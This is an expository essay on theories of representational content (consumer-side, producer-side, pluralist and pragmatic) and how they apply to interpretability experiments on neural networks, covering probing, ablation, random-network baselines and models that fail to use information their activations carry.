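1. A consumer-side theory explains what it is for a representation to be true in terms of successful behaviour.
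2. If success explains truth, truth can't also explain success.
3. On such a theory, therefore, having a true representation can't explain why behaviour succeeds.
4. But it often does explain this. John went to the fridge and got a beer partly because he truly believed there was beer in it.

Shea compares the consumer-side explanation to that of Molière's doctor, who says a drug sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". He accepts that mentioning a true representation still rules out luck or someone else's help, but he thinks it doesn't explain why true representations lead to success.

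His remedy is to add an input condition. A state *R* must carry *correlational information* about its content *C*, which means that within some region and period

*P*(*C* | *R* occurs) > *P*(*C* | *R* does not occur),

and that this holds for a common natural reason, often a causal link. The region matters because the alarm calls of some birds go with cats in towns and with sparrowhawks in the countryside. On Shea's theory, *R* represents *C* if:

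- a producer and a consumer cooperate by means of a range of states like *R*
- *R* carries correlational information about *C*
- the evolutionary explanation of why the system exists today mentions that *R* carried this information
- *C* is the condition that made the consumer's responses to *R* succeed.

Suppose someone asks why the review classifier got an angry review right. A purely consumer-side answer is that the unit's firing was true, meaning that the review met the condition under which raising the complaint score gives the right verdict. This comes close to saying that the classifier succeeded because the conditions for success held. Shea can add that a review is more likely to be a complaint when the unit fires (80%, compared with 17.5% when it doesn't fire), because angry customers use more exclamation marks.

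The extra condition is easy to meet. Suppose an eagle is near on one occasion in 10,000, and one vervet eagle call in 100 is made when an eagle is near. The call still makes an eagle about a hundred times more likely, so even a monkey that gives mostly false alarms meets the condition. In the classifier, both "exclamation marks" and "complaint" meet it, and the success condition then selects "complaint". Shea's theory therefore places a condition on the producer, but the consumer usually determines the content.

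Artiga thinks that consumer-side theorists have a good reply to the charge of circularity, and that if their theory is circular, Shea's probably is too. There is some reason to agree. The correlation explains why the classifier is right more often than it would be without the unit. But whether any one verdict is correct depends on whether that review really was a complaint, and this is already part of both theories. Shea's argument for caring about information is therefore stronger when we explain a record of success than a single success.

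### Correlations that explain success at a task

Shea's 2018 book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a broader account that relies less on evolution. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, summarises part of it. A component of a system represents a property when it carries correlational information about the property and that information helps explain how the system performs a *task function*. A task function is something that the system does robustly and that selection or learning has stabilised.

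"Robustly" means the system gets the same result despite small changes in its circumstances. One of Shea's examples is a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by different routes as conditions change. Describing the nerves and muscles involved would give us a different explanation for each route. If the squirrel represents the feeder's location, one explanation covers them all.

Since learning can stabilise a task function, the account extends to neural networks. It also addresses a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate has no history, so theories that base content on evolution imply that its states mean nothing. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea accepts that the duplicate has no settled contents at first, but thinks it acquires them as it learns from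 feedback. By the same reasoning, a network whose random starting weights happened to match those of a trained classifier would represent nothing until some process stabilised what it did.

It is less clear which process counts for a language model. Harding points out that developers train these models in several stages with different objectives, and that users then give them tasks nobody trained them for. A model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, and she thinks it is unclear whether such learning stabilises anything. If a feature helps explain success at several tasks, Shea's account may give it a different content for each.

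Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts much of this account but objects to its link with success. A map of Toronto is still a map even if its owner always holds it the wrong way round and so reliably gets lost. Yetman therefore requires only that a state carry information about something, that the system can exploit this information to produce robust behaviour related to that thing, and that the state play a causal role in the behaviour, even if the behaviour robustly fails.

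The Toronto map example shows that a state can keep its content when a system misuses it. But the map's makers had already given it a meaning, and an activation has no such maker. If later layers had always read a feature "the wrong way round", it is hard to see what would make that reading wrong. Shea uses success at a task as the standard, while Yetman leaves open how to determine content.

### A producer condition for animal signals

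Stegmann's theory of animal signals relies on the consumer. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, starts similarly, with the condition under which receivers benefit from their response, but also requires that whatever a signal represents be among the causes that make senders produce it.

Common marmosets, for example, give a particular call when they see insects but not when they see fruit. Marmosets that hear it start to search for insects. Insects are valuable to marmosets for their protein, so a theory based only on benefit seems to imply that the call means "protein-rich objects". But marmosets can't recognise protein as such, and the biologists who studied the call say it signals insects. Withrington's condition gives this result, because insects cause the call and protein as such does not.

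The condition also addresses the worry that a vervet's leopard call might mean "hungry leopard". Millikan answered a similar worry, about how male hoverflies detect mates, by saying that a state can have such a specific content only if its producer is sensitive to signs of it. Withrington objects that her notion of sensitivity amounts to correlation. On the past occasions when climbing a tree made a difference, the leopard was hungry or had cubs to feed, so the call did correlate with hungry leopards. Shea's input condition faces the same objection, because a call that makes the presence of a leopard more likely also makes the presence of a hungry leopard more likely, so "hungry leopard" meets the condition.

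Withrington tests theories of content against biologists' descriptions of animals, arguing that these descriptions have empirical support and help explain behaviour. This is a better test than philosophers' intuitions about frogs, but it is harder to apply to neural networks. Interpretability researchers don't have an equally settled practice of labelling features, and they want a theory partly to help them choose between labels.

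### Harding's three criteria

Harding turns the idea of requiring both ends into a set of experiments on neural networks. She suggests that a layer represents a property *Z* if it meets three criteria:

- *Information*: the layer's activations carry information about *Z*.
- *Use*: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent *Z* for some input.

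Harding includes the last criterion because researchers often want to explain a model's failures. She intends the criteria as building blocks for rival theories rather than as a complete theory, and says they do little to determine which of several possible contents a state has.

To apply them, she cuts the model in two at the layer being studied. The *encoder* is everything before the cut and turns an input *s* into an activation *h*(*s*). The *decoder* is everything after the cut and turns *h*(*s*) into the model's output. (A sparse autoencoder also has parts with these names, but they belong to a separate network.) A task consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is, such as the model's error.

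For Harding, the vehicle is the whole pattern of activations across the task's inputs. One activation on its own carries no mutual information about anything, because a message can't reduce uncertainty if it is the only one possible.

A successful probe is enough to establish Information. Its average error (measured as cross-entropy) is never less than the uncertainty about *Z* that remains given the activation, so the activation carries at least as much information about *Z* as the initial uncertainty minus that error. In the review classifier, the initial uncertainty about complaints is 0.88 bits. If a probe on the exclamation-mark unit has an average error of 0.68 bits, the unit carries at least 0.20 bits of information about complaints.

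Use is more difficult because, although we know every calculation the decoder performs, we can't simply read off how it treats parts of speech or the sentiment of a review. Harding therefore uses probes in place of the decoder. Let *G*(*Z*) be the set of probes that could plausibly resemble the decoder's way of reading *Z*. If the decoder is linear, for example, the probes should be linear too. An experimenter can't tell which probe is closest to the decoder, so an intervention has to work on every successful probe in the set.

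### The ablate, control and correct interventions

An intervention *a* replaces the activation *h* with *a*(*h*). A probe *g* turns an activation into probabilities for the possible values of *Z*, and *H* measures the uncertainty of those probabilities in bits. Harding also needs a measure of how far one set of probabilities, *q*, is from another, *p*. She uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*),

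which is zero when the two are identical. With *p* now standing for the true probabilities of the values of *Z*, her conditions are:

- *Ablate*: *H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*)) for every successful *g* in *G*(*Z*). Every stand-in becomes less certain about *Z*.
- *Control*: *D*(*g*(*h*) ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0 for every successful *g* in *G*(*Y*), where *Y* is any other property. The stand-ins for other properties give almost the same answers as before.
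- *Correct*: *D*(*p* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) < *D*(*p* ‖ *g*(*h*)) for every successful *g* in *G*(*Z*). Every stand-in moves closer to the truth about *Z*.

An "ablate" intervention has to meet the "ablate" and "control" conditions. If it makes the output worse, the model was using its information about *Z* on that input. A "correct" intervention has to meet the "correct" and "control" conditions. If it makes the output better, the activation misrepresented *Z*. Harding's ablation is milder than the usual kind because it only has to reduce the information about *Z*, not remove it.

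The control condition guards against wrongly concluding that a model uses a piece of information. Suppose a model has to fill in the verb in "The man with the children … at us", and it stops preferring "waves" to "wave" when we disrupt its information about which nouns are singular. If our change also scrambled its information about the sentence's grammatical structure, the model may have failed because it could no longer tell which noun was the subject.

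### The case of "waltzes"

Harding illustrates the method with an imagined error by BERT, a language model that researchers can train further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. BERT reads

"John danced waltzes across the room"

and wrongly calls it ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb, when here it is a noun.

To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose that only nouns and verbs are possible and that every stand-in probe gives the same probabilities.

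| Activation | Probability of noun | Probability of verb | Uncertainty (bits) | Divergence from the truth (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| After an ablate intervention | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After a correct intervention | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

The experimenter applies the correct intervention and checks that probes for other properties, such as the part of speech of "danced", still give similar outputs. If BERT now gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the activation misrepresented "waltzes". If that probability stays the same or falls, the explanation fails for this layer, even though every probe's output was "verb". The experimenter can then repeat the test at other layers.

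The definitions also handle errors awkwardly. The ablate intervention in the middle row of the table brings the probes closer to the truth, because it replaces a confident wrong answer with uncertainty. If the researcher's explanation is right, this intervention may well improve BERT's verdict. By Harding's definition, BERT would then not be using its part-of-speech information on this sentence, even though that information caused the error. An experimenter would therefore have to establish Use on other sentences, where BERT gets the part of speech right.

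The definition of misrepresentation may also be too broad. Suppose the probes had given "noun" a probability of 0.90, and raising it to 0.99 made BERT slightly more confident that the sentence was grammatical. Taken literally, the definition would count the original activation as a misrepresentation even though it favoured the right answer. Harding says that in practice representation will come in degrees, with a threshold that depends on what we want to explain. A similar threshold for misrepresentation would exclude this case, but someone would have to choose it.

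### Which probes can stand in for the model?

Harding concedes that she can't say exactly which probes belong in *G*(*Z*), and calls this an open problem. Architecture and probe size give some guidance, and she suggests choosing the simplest probes that reach a given level of success. These constraints still leave many candidates.

The choice of probe set, *G*(*Z*), can change the result in either direction. If the set is too small, an intervention may stop every probe in it from recovering *Z* while the decoder still reads *Z* in some other way. The output then stays the same, and we wrongly conclude that the model wasn't using the information. One common method trains a linear probe, removes the information it uses from the activation, and repeats this until linear probes fail. Harding notes that a nonlinear probe can still recover the property, so the method works as an ablation only if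 the decoder reads the property linearly. If the set is too large, it may be impossible to find an intervention that affects every probe in it without disturbing the probes for other properties.

She suggests some ways to make the problem manageable:

- Train several different probes and treat them as a sample from the set. This costs little, because the experimenter can store the activations and doesn't have to run the model again.
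- Treat only the next layer as the decoder. Researchers can translate that layer's output into a provisional prediction and see whether the intervention changes it. A single layer can read a property in fewer ways than the whole rest of the model.
- Control for the properties that appear in some plausible explanation of the model's behaviour, since nobody can control for every property. An experimenter can then check whether the intervention disturbs them more than a random change of the same size does.

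The framework also gives a new reason to use Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which detect probes that can memorise random labels. Harding sees them as a way to narrow down *G*(*Z*), on the assumption that the decoder doesn't read the property by memorising. That assumption seems reasonable for grammar but less safe for a model's knowledge of particular people or places, much of which may be memorised.

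*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts the three criteria in its account of what mechanistic interpretability tries to explain. It treats any pattern of activations that meets them as a representation, but it changes the test for misrepresentation. The new test takes information about *Z* from the activation for one input and inserts it into the activation for another. If this predictably makes the model more likely to mistake the second input for one that has *Z*, the layer can misrepresent *Z*.

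In the review classifier, we could copy the unit's firing from an angry review into a calm one and see whether the complaint score rises. This is easier than finding a correct intervention, but it shows only that an experimenter can cause an error, not which errors the model makes by itself. Harding also warned that such experiments assume the donor activation represents its own input correctly. If the donor were one of the 40 delighted reviews, then on the "complaint" reading we would be copying a mistake and treating it as correct.

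### When the two ends disagree

A definition that requires both suitable causes and suitable uses works well when both indicate the same content. The exclamation-mark unit is a test case where they indicate different content.

| Account | Condition on the producer | Condition on the consumer | Content of the unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shea (2007) | Firing makes *C* more likely | *C* explains past success | "Complaint" |
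| Withrington | *C* is among the causes of firing | *C* makes the response beneficial | "Complaint", if complaining counts as a cause of firing; otherwise perhaps nothing |
| Harding | A probe can recover *Z* | Ablating *Z* makes the output worse | Undetermined |

Shea's conditions give one answer because the consumer's condition determines it almost entirely. Neander's theory also gives one answer, but there the producer's condition determines it. So an account can include conditions on both the producer and the consumer, yet always use the same one to determine the answer when the two conflict.

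Withrington's conditions have more equal weight, so it is possible that no label satisfies both. Exclamation marks cause the unit to fire, but raising the score is useful because a complaint is present. If we trace the causes back past the punctuation to the customer's annoyance, "complaint" may satisfy both conditions. If we stop at the punctuation, neither label does, and the unit would represent nothing. That is an odd conclusion about a state that reliably helps the classifier succeed.

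On Harding's account, the difficulty comes from the control condition. Silencing the unit removes information about both exclamation marks and complaints. Because the unit is either on or off, it can't be changed in a way that affects only one, so no intervention on the unit alone counts as an ablation of either property. Harding accepts that in some cases like this, it may be indeterminate which property the activations represent.

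We could drop the control condition and compare the labels by the errors the unit makes under each. If the unit represents "exclamation marks", it makes no errors on the 1,000 reviews. If it represents "complaint", it is wrong on the 40 delighted reviews, and silencing it there moves the probes closer to the truth and improves the output. So "complaint" can explain some of the classifier's failures in a way that "exclamation marks" can't. But this favours "complaint" only if we want to explain the failures.

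Some states may not have a single determinate content. Bergman defends this position, comparing indeterminate content to vagueness, and argues that accepting it would not be catastrophic for theories that base content on function. The word "bald" is meaningful even though we can't say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have. For the exclamation-mark unit, however, the rival labels differ over 180 of the 1,000 reviews (the 40 delighted ones and the 140 complaints on which the unit is inactive). This disagreement goes beyond borderline cases, and a researcher who accepts the indeterminacy still has to say which label they are using when they report how often the unit is right.

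### Information, usable information and used information

Pluralists avoid the stalemate by giving up the search for one definition. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, say that even they may not all agree on one concept of representation. They distinguish states that carry information, states that a system could use, and states that it does use. They don't rank the three, since each suits a different kind of research.

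The information level is the most permissive. Any internal state that depends statistically on something, other than by coincidence, represents it. A heart rate represents excitement, and every hidden layer of a network represents the network's input. Most machine-learning researchers use "represent" this way, which lets them compare the mathematical properties of different layers without first settling a philosophical question. For instance, they can ask whether a layer keeps everything relevant to a task and discards the rest.

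This notion can't explain errors. Someone wearing glasses with prisms that reverse left and right might reach to the wrong side of a cup, but their visual system carries as much information about the cup's location as anyone else's, so on this notion nothing has gone wrong inside it. The notion also allows too many contents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a light patch beside a dark one would represent an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a piece of texture, all at once.

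At the usable level, a state must carry information that is relevant to the system's goals, or carry it in a format that the system could read, or both. These can come apart:

- The retina carries information about which object someone is looking at, which is useful for many tasks, but later parts of the brain have to do a lot of processing before a simple decoder can read it.
- A rat's brain might carry information about the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable format, although texture doesn't help the rat find its way. The same information would become useful if the rat wanted to climb out.

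Most probing experiments belong at this level, because a researcher who uses a linear probe assumes that linear information is usable. The notion also explains what the early layers of a network achieve. By the data-processing inequality, they can't add information about the input, but they can make existing information usable. The notion also suits engineers who adapt a trained network to a new task, since they need the right information in the right format, whether or not the original network used it.

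This level allows for error, but only relative to an assumed task. Part of the human visual system might respond to an electrical socket as if it were a face. We can describe the response as correctly representing "a face or something like one" or, if we assume that the task is to identify other people, as a misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues admit that nothing at this level settles which task, or which kind of decoder, we should assume. Analysis at this level also can't show that the system uses the information.

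At the used level, a state has to affect later processing or behaviour. When people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, many parts of the brain carry information about the dots' directions, but perhaps only some of them affect the judgement. To find those parts, researchers have to intervene or make careful inferences from behaviour. If frogs attack a cardboard shape as readily as a worm, for example, they probably aren't relying on anything that only the worm has.

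This notion can identify the state responsible for a particular mistake. It also allows for *misuse*, where a state carries the right information but the rest of the system responds to it wrongly, as may happen with the prism glasses. Its main practical drawback is that causes are hard to isolate, at least in brains. It also excludes states that matter only for later learning. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase without understanding it can't yet respond to anyone with it, but the memory may help once they learn the language.

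| Level | What it can tell us about the review classifier | What it can't tell us |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | The layer carries information about the hour, exclamation marks and complaints | Whether any of this matters to the classifier, or what counts as an error |
| Usable | A simple probe can read the hour, so engineers could build a new tool on it | Whether the classifier itself uses the hour |
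| Used | Later layers respond to the unit's firing but not to the hour | Whether the unit means "exclamation marks" or "complaint" |

Baker and colleagues say that facts about how brain activity is used often don't settle what it means. For example, researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain detects prey and drives the attack, but there is still a debate over whether its activity means "frog food" or "small moving object".

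### Pragmatic accounts of content

Pluralists usually choose between notions for practical reasons, and pragmatists apply the same thinking to content, or what a state is about. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that a computational theory describes a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes. She thinks we add a description of what the mechanism's states are about as a gloss, to connect the mathematics with the task we want to explain.

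On this view, the basic facts about the exclamation-mark unit are what makes it fire and how much it adds to the complaint score. "Exclamation marks" is a good label for predicting when the unit fires, and "complaint" is a good label for explaining what it contributes to sorting reviews. No further fact determines which label gives the unit's real content.

Rosa Cao, however, sets a stricter standard for ascribing content, which some labels fail. She is one of Baker's co-authors, and Harding associates her approach with "representational pragmatism". As Yetman quotes her, changing a representation should change later behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". If we silence the unit and complaint scores fall, the label "complaint" explains the result directly, and "exclamation marks" explains it if we add that later layers treat the marks as evidence of a complaint.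 A label that mentions the hour fails, because changing the information about the hour has no effect.

A common worry about pragmatism is that it makes content depend on the observer. Baker and colleagues discuss cases in which content plausibly does depend on the observer this way. For example, a security system might record someone's brain activity and use the pattern to identify them, whatever that activity represented for the brain. But scientists who study a brain normally want to know what its states do for that brain. Although their interests determine which task they study, which states help with that task depends on the brain.

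### What remains to argue about

Under pluralism, some of the original disagreements disappear once each side says which notion of a feature it is using. The two researchers who labelled the unit "exclamation marks" and "complaint" are both right if the first means that the unit carries information about the marks and the second means that later layers use it to detect complaints. Similarly, a privacy researcher can say that the classifier represents the hour because someone with access to the activations could recover it, while an engineer can deny this because the hour has no effect on any verdict.

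Baker and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, there is little point in asking which notion "really" is representation. They still think it is a matter of fact whether a system has the structure that a researcher attributes to it. They also leave aside work that may need a richer notion, such as theories that representation explains consciousness or distinguishes minds from other things.

The debate about content is harder to dissolve, because it can arise between people who both work at the used level. Two researchers could agree about everything that makes the unit fire, all the effects of its firing and its entire training history. They would then make the same predictions about any new review, but could still disagree about whether the unit was wrong on the 40 delighted reviews. Shea and Withrington would say that one of the researchers is mistaken about the unit's content, while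 Egan would say that they have chosen different glosses.

The pragmatic answer seems more convincing for this unit, because it is hard to find a decision that depends on which researcher is right. Someone who thinks the unit is wrong might retrain the earlier layers to distinguish angry exclamation marks from happy ones. Someone who thinks the later layers misuse a correct signal might retrain them to check for words like "love" before raising the score. Either change could fix the 40 verdicts, and an engineer would choose between them by cost and side effects.

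The case is different when people draw conclusions about one level from evidence about another. Suppose an auditor trains a successful probe and reports that a hiring model "represents" applicants' gender. A reader may well infer that gender affects the model's decisions. If no later layer uses the information, that inference is false under any theory of content. At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues informally asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when thinking about representations and which level their publications supported. Some thought in terms of use but had published evidence only of usability, and nobody reported the reverse. The sample was small, but it suggests that some researchers who publish probing results privately have use in mind.

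## Does information that the model never uses count?

A probe on one layer of the review classifier can recover the hour a customer wrote a review, although no later layer uses the hour. On a purely informational account, the layer represents the hour because an observer could learn it from the activation. On a consumer-side account, it doesn't, because the hour makes no difference to whether anything the classifier does succeeds or fails.

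Producer-side theorists don't all take the first view. Dretske's mature theory and Neander's both tie content to function, and training gave the classifier no reason to keep the hour, so on both theories the hour isn't represented. Only the purely informational account counts it as represented, and that account fits common usage in machine learning. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call all decodable information "represented" and use a separate term, "computationally implicated", for the part that later computation uses. They point to the same distinction in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it.

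### Encoding what the task can't reward

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied how a network comes to hold information it has no use for by deliberately making a property useless. Their networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers kept only the 69,652 pairs, from a dataset of 392,702, in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network sort them. They trained other networks on the same number of mixed-tense pairs for comparison. They then trained probes for tense on separate sentences, half in the past tense and half in the present. They did the same for whether the subject and object were singular or plural.

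The results below are for a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its hidden states. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Probe accuracy (%) | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-trained word vectors, property varies in training | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| Pre-trained word vectors, property constant in training | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
| Random word vectors, property varies in training | 63.8 | 68.5 | 63.9 |
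| Random word vectors, property constant in training | 63.1 | 69.1 | 63.8 |

Making the property useless hardly changed how well a probe could recover it. The rules that picked out past-tense sentences agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense pairs were probably included. But those pairs seem unlikely to explain why the accuracies were so close.

The starting word vectors made a much bigger difference. The pre-trained vectors came from earlier training on a large body of text, where tense may well have been useful. So some information that is unused in one task is left over from another. This can't explain all the unused information, since probes still beat chance when the vectors started out random.

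An artificial task shows the effect more cleanly. Networks received two strings of letters and had to determine whether both began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings, but it was irrelevant to the answer. Probes could still detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance. They did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, although those networks performed the main task just as well. Spare capacity therefore seems to affect how much irrelevant information survives. On a purely informational account, the larger network represents the *c* better than the smaller one, even though neither needs it for the task.

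### Removing what a probe can read

Some properties can't help with the training task, but more often a property might help, and researchers want to know whether it does. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing a property from BERT's last layer and measuring how well the model could still predict words. They used the method that Harding discusses, deleting directions until linear probes could no longer detect the property. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

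BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Guessing the commonest label (%) | Word prediction without the property (%) | Word prediction without as many random directions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
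| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows are like the hour in the review classifier. Probes find phrase boundaries quite well, yet removing that information does no harm. The first row is less informative than it looks, because removing the information required deleting 738 directions, and deleting that many at random does nearly as much damage. Part of speech with 12 tags gives the clearest evidence of use.

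Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing each property. Six properties are few to base a general claim on, but the result for phrase boundaries alone shows that a property can be easy to decode and make no difference to a particular prediction.

In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Removing the same information from a middle layer did more damage than removing it from most other layers. So the earlier result doesn't show that BERT never uses phrase boundaries, because information that is unused in one layer, on one kind of input, can be slightly useful elsewhere.

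### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, went further by studying language models with no learned computation. They took Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. In one version they kept the trained word vectors, and in others they randomised these too. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, using the methods described earlier.

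In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. In a further control, which gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, the labels scored close to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect an absence of structure, but a high score doesn't establish that training produced the structure.

Where could the structure come from, if not from training? One possibility is that it is already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of properties, nearly all of them zero for any given word, and the columns of *D* are their directions. If the layer multiplies its input by a random matrix *W*, the result is

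*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

The directions have changed, but the list *z* is the same, so an autoencoder can still find it. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks may make such structure more pronounced. They did not determine which explanation matters more.

Features in untrained networks cause trouble for more than one theory. A purely informational account implies that an untrained network represents whatever words its features respond to, which may be acceptable to someone who thinks of representation as a kind of correlation. But a consumer-side account based only on present effects also has difficulty excluding these features, because the network's later layers do respond to them, and changing one would normally change the output. However, the later layers' response doesn't help perform any task. Papineau and Millikan can exclude the features because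 no selection process preserved that response.

Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find something worthwhile in trained models. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased from early layers to late ones, whereas features of random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Training therefore changes the features in a way that average label scores don't capture.

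In a related experiment, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the model trained but randomised part of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they report results for autoencoders in which either the dictionary's directions or the weights that determine when each element is active stayed at or near random values. On activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these nearly matched ordinary autoencoders. Their labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for predicting chosen concepts from single elements, and 0.73 and 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour.

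The last result matters most here because it comes from a test of downstream effects. Researchers can change a model's behaviour in the intended way using a dictionary whose elements are partly arbitrary. So an effect on behaviour shows that the model uses something in the part of the activation they changed, but it doesn't show whether the model itself divides the activation the way the dictionary does.

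### Models that answer worse than their activations allow

Using idle information would sometimes help vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model, though there was no reason to expect it to help in the earlier cases. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with direct readouts of their image encoders on six visual tasks, such as finding the point in one image that corresponds to a point in another. The encoders had the information, but the full models often performed near chance. Probes at each layer stayed about as accurate as the encoder, and learned prompts helped only a little. Fu and colleagues therefore conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret the visual information.

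*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports a slightly different result. On tasks that involve dividing an image into regions, visual information builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. If information disappears before the answer forms, the model fails partly because it has lost that information. The two studies used different tasks and measurements, so both could be right.

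Zou and Marttinen (2026) give the most detailed evidence in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*. They asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera. Nearer objects usually sit lower in a picture, so they rendered 500 scenes in which the nearer object sat higher. On these scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right object only 42.8% of the time, while a linear readout of its activations was right 99.0% of the time.

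Such a result could be misleading if the readout relied on something other than the image. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) repeats a warning that probes can exaggerate how much a model's activations reflect the image unless experimenters also test with the image removed. When Zou and Marttinen substituted a plain grey image, the readout's accuracy fell to 63%, and with the wrong image it fell to 49%. They had also trained the readout on scenes where neither size nor height revealed the answer.

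Depth information has some influence on Qwen's answers, but simpler cues often outweigh it. On real photographs, the model's answers already tended to agree with the depth readout. Such partial influence is probably common, so a yes-or-no question about whether a model uses information will often be too coarse.

Similar gaps exist for facts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a question relative to a method of scoring answers:

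*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

A scoring method is external if it uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, and internal if it can also use activations. The model has *hidden knowledge* if some internal method gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external one. The experiment compared three external methods with one internal method, a linear probe that read the activation produced by a question together with a candidate answer. It used about 1,700 questions, with 1,000 sampled answers to each.

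One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B was far more likely to answer "BMW". Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of them. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true, the probability it gave to "True" ranked five pairs correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly.

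The probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than the best external method's, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The experiment doesn't quite show that the right answer is present but unused in the model while it writes the wrong one. The probe reads an activation that occurs only when someone supplies the candidate answer, and if the model never produces "Volvo Buses", that activation never occurs in normal use. The model also did better at judging answers than at producing them, so it can use some of the information when prompted to judge an answer. A better prompt might reveal more, since the experiment used only three external methods.

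### Used information that is hard to see

Two properties can also account for very different shares of the variance in a model's activations even when the model uses them in the same way. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network trained to output two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network output both without error on new inputs, and its final layer used each in the same way. In the activations just before that layer, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

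Someone who ranked the properties by how much of the activation they explain would conclude that the easy one mattered about ten times as much as the hard one, even though the network's task gave them equal importance. Part of the difference arises because the network learns easy properties first and they take up more of the activation. The gap narrows if researchers train the network on the hard property first. Most of the remaining variation was irrelevant to the output, so ignoring variance altogether wouldn't solve the problem either.

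Lampinen and colleagues' extreme example is *homomorphic encryption*, a way of computing with encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version needs only addition, though real schemes allow far more complicated calculations. Suppose we hide the secret numbers 3 and 4 by adding the random numbers 50 and 20. A machine that receives 53 and 24 can add them to get 77, and anyone who knows the random numbers can subtract their sum, 70, to recover 7. The machine's result depends on the secret numbers (changing the 3 to a 5 raises the result by 2), but they would be very hard to read with a probe on the machine.

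No trained network is known to encode information in a form this hard to decode, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that practical limits push networks towards simpler formats. The example still shows that failing to decode a property with a simple probe is poor evidence that the computation doesn't depend on it. Their practical standard counts activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the content and changing the activity affects behaviour in the expected way. By this standard, the activity that encodes the hour isn't a representation, because researchers can decode the hour but changing that activity doesn't affect behaviour in the expected way.

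### The case for counting unused information

The most practical argument for counting the hour is that someone may want to use it later. Suppose the company behind the review classifier trains a new output on the old layer to predict when customers write, so that it can plan its support shifts. A researcher who had said that the layer contained nothing about time would have misled the company. Ravichander and colleagues warn against concluding that a model uses information because a probe can find it, but they accept that probes are informative for someone who wants to reuse a layer in this way.

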